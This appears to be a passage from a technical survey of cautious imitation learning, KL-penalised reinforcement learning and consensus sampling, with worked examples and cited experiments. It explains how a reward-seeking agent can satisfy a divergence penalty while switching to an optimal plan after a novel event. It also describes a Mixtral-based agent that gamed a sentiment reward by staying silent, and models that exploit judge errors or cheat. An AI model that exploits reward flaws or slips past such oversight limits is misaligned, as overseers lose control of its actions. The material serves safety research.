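The imitator starts with a countable list of policies that the mentor might be following. It gives each a prior weight and, like Mentee, updates the weights only when the mentor acts. It then ranks the policies by weight. A policy counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Write $\Pi^\alpha$ for the plausible policies. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks the mentor to act with whatever probability is left over:

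$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha}\pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h).$$

Here is an example with a driver at a fork, three models of the driver and $\alpha = 0.05$:

| | Weight | Left | Right | Off the road | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Bayesian mixture | | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.02 | |
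| Imitator | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

An imitator that sampled from the mixture would leave the road 2% of the time. The cautious imitator never leaves it on its own, because two plausible models assign that action zero probability.

If Model 2 is true, the car turns left with a total probability of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is 1.3 times the mentor's own rate. As long as the true policy is among the plausible ones, no action's probability can be more than this factor, $1+\theta$, times the mentor's. A bad model on the list can lower an action's probability and so cause more questions, but it can't make the imitator act. Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents this as a way to limit "mesa-optimizers", models that contain a hidden planner with goals of its own.

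### How many questions, and how much safety?

With probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^m)$, the mentor's true policy $\pi^m$ stays among the plausible ones forever. The imitator's questions also become rare:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta(h_{<t})^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^m)}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The cube has a simple origin. The plausible models' squared disagreement has a finite total on the data the imitator sees, but it sees the mentor's choice only when it asks, which adds another factor of $\theta$.

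With two actions, a true policy of weight 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.001$, the chance of ever losing the true policy is at most 1%. The bound is then about $5 \times 10^{11}$, so it doesn't guarantee any saving over asking the mentor at every step until the imitator has taken that many steps. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. Letting the mentor act alone at first could help, as with the pessimistic agent of 2020.

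The imitator did much better in simulation than the bound guarantees. The mentor worked for a travel agency and chose four features of a restaurant for each of three clients, who quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the mentor. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the mentor for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients made requests on three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of requests.

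The safety theorem concerns any bad event $B$ within the first $t$ steps. Let $p$ be its probability if the mentor had acted throughout, and let $s$ be the bound on questions above. The probability that the imitator's run includes $B$, with the true policy still on the plausible list, is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{27\,W(z)^3}, \qquad z = \frac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}},$$

where $W$ is the function that solves $W(z)e^{W(z)} = z$. As $p$ goes to zero, so does the bound, but only at a logarithmic pace. In the two-action example, over 1,000 steps, the bound drops below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $e^{-800{,}000}$. The theorem therefore gives firm protection against things the mentor would never do, and almost none, in numbers, against things the mentor would do once in a million years. It also requires the mentor's policy to be on the list, and the environment must respond to an action in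 the same way whoever takes it.

### Imitating a mediocre mentor

In the bandit, a perfect copy of a coin-flipping mentor earns only as much as the mentor. Kosoy's agent and Mentee also use the rewards, so they settle on the better arm.

Imitators can sometimes beat the people they learn from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on chess transcripts that sometimes played better than every player in the data when sampled at low temperature, which favours the moves the model rates most probable. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect "skill denoising" and adds that a model can also select among its sources' skills or generalise from them. But the coin-flipper's choices contain no information about which arm is better, so no way of sampling from them would help. An agent meant to beat its mentor reliably needs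 some other signal, usually reward.

### Reward with a penalty for straying

The common way to combine the two is to train a model by imitation first, then train it further for reward while penalising it for moving away from the imitation $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is there because a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. The best policy under this objective, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, is

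$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

An action with zero probability under $\pi_0$ keeps zero probability, whatever its reward, but training can make an action with a small probability very likely. Suppose that, because of a flaw in the reward, leaving the road earns 1 and turning either way earns 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. If $\pi_0$ is the Bayesian mixture from the table, the weight of leaving the road grows from 0.02 to $0.02 \times e^{10} \approx 440$, against 0.98 for the other two actions together. The trained agent leaves the road 99.8% of the time. Its divergence from the mixture is only 3.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so it receives a penalty of 0.39 and a reward of nearly 1. If the mentor never leaves the road, the agent's divergence from the mentor is infinite.

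Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, trace the problem to the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{mentor}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, but the imitator can still assign 1% probability to something the mentor never does, because this adds only 0.01 nats to that divergence. The penalty on the agent keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. Neither limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{mentor})$.

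### The price of doing something unprecedented

One might hope that a good imitator, with enough data, would give such actions so little probability that no agent could afford them. The main theorem shows otherwise for an ideal Bayesian imitator, whose list contains every policy a program can express and favours short programs. Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time. Then some policy gets nearly the highest attainable reward from that point on, by the agent's own model of the world, and its total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most

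$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d.$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$, $U$ is the reward function, $v\xi$ is a number that sets how good a plan a search program looks for, and $d$ is a small constant. The proof follows.

1. Take any model of the mentor and add an instruction: once $E$ has happened, search for a plan that gets nearly the maximum reward, and follow it. The new model is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than the old one.
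2. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative weights.
3. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore still gives a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to the idea that the mentor will now start maximising reward.
4. An agent that does exactly this diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

The pessimistic agent of 2020 is safe because the same kind of hypothesis predicts a punishment, but here such a hypothesis allows the agent to act.

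With $\Delta = 100$, the agent diverges from the imitator once, by at most 100 bits. Averaged over a million steps, that is 0.0001 bits per step, which would look like near-perfect imitation. The agent can also copy the imitator exactly until a suitable event occurs, and use all of the permitted divergence then.

More data hardly helps, because watching the mentor for longer changes the bound only in that more of the simplest events have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a step whose number has a short description is itself a simple event, and there is always another such step ahead.

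Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because the agent could move a little probability to whatever action has the highest expected reward, even if the imitation is perfect and the mentor never takes that action.

The theorem doesn't show that imitation itself is dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take over the world, since no human ever has and an imitator that did would be a very poor one. They reject David Krueger's argument that imitators will come to plan optimally because "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". Their position is compatible with the theorem, even though the theorem depends on optimal behaviour being simple. If the imitator gives optimal planning a probability of $2^{-100}$, sampling from it will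 practically never produce such a plan, but a reward-seeking agent searches for the plan and can follow it by departing from the imitator by 100 bits.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

No one can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

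A constant penalty per token didn't work well. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network whose total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation, depending on the agent. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

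With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are short, so many fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success.

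GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and rated Mixtral's own teacher higher than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and higher than the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, silences became more frequent for the 20-nat agents and stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat ones. A low divergence per token therefore does not rule out large changes in behavior over a long conversation.

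A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would keep answering a student with silence in even that share of real conversations. This is a guess, since they didn't measure it, and text from the web contains plenty of odd transcripts. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for a different reason than the theorem's policies, which are simple because they are optimal. The experiment does show that after an agent diverges once to push a predictive model into a simple pattern, it can stay there with almost no further divergence.

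### Later tests of the penalty

The penalty was also unreliable in the two 2026 tests below, though neither singles out unprecedented situations. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to get high scores from a judge model, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the trained models exploited the first judge's errors to a similar degree at every weight.

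*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that the penalty can do harm. In one setting, training had made the model cheat less than a baseline tied to the base model. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulls a model towards the base model's mixture of honest and cheating solutions, so it helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

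Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had such a penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work leaves it out.

### Staying close to a cautious imitator

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to measure divergence from the imitator that acts only as far as its models agree. If the true policy is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor does. It follows that

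$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{mentor}),$$

so any agent within its budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the mentor. At the fork, leaving the road now costs an infinite amount. They sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

When the models disagree too much, every action may exceed the budget, and the agent has to stop or ask the mentor. The budget also limits how far the agent can improve on a mediocre mentor. If the mentor picks arms by coin flip, always pulling arm B uses 0.69 nats per step, so a budget of 20 nats lasts 28 steps. Spread over 1,000 steps, the same budget lets the agent pull B 60% of the time and, if B is good, earn 0.68 per step instead of 0.65. A bigger budget would allow more improvement and still exclude anything the mentor would never do.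 But it would also allow rare blunders, because an action the mentor takes once in a million times uses only 14 nats.

Nobody has tested the remedy, because no one knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a large model. Several separately trained models could stand in for the list of plausible policies. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the possibility that matters.

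*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that does run on existing models. The algorithm draws an output from one of $k$ models at random and computes the probability that each of the $k$ models gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these values divided by the average of all $k$, and abstains after $R$ failed attempts. The risk of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and nobody has to know which ones those are. With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, the three models of the driver give exactly the imitator's row in the table, with abstaining in place of asking. Three attempts would reduce abstention from 30% to 2.7%. The main obstacle is that the algorithm mostly abstains when the models overlap very little, as even harmless language models often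 do. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify unsafe models from failed attempts and exclude them.

In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter raised the more basic objection that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another wasn't convinced that reward is any better, since both reward and normal behaviour have to be extrapolated to new situations. The reply was that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it.

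The objection seems right about steps the mentor would never take, which the remedy forbids whether they are brilliant or disastrous. It is weaker for unusual combinations of ordinary steps. A plan of 20 steps, each of which the mentor would take one time in ten, uses 46 nats, so an agent with that budget could carry it out even though the mentor would almost never do so. Cohen and colleagues promise only "decently-superhuman performance". Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent has no such budget, but it too must leave simple unprecedented acts to its mentors.
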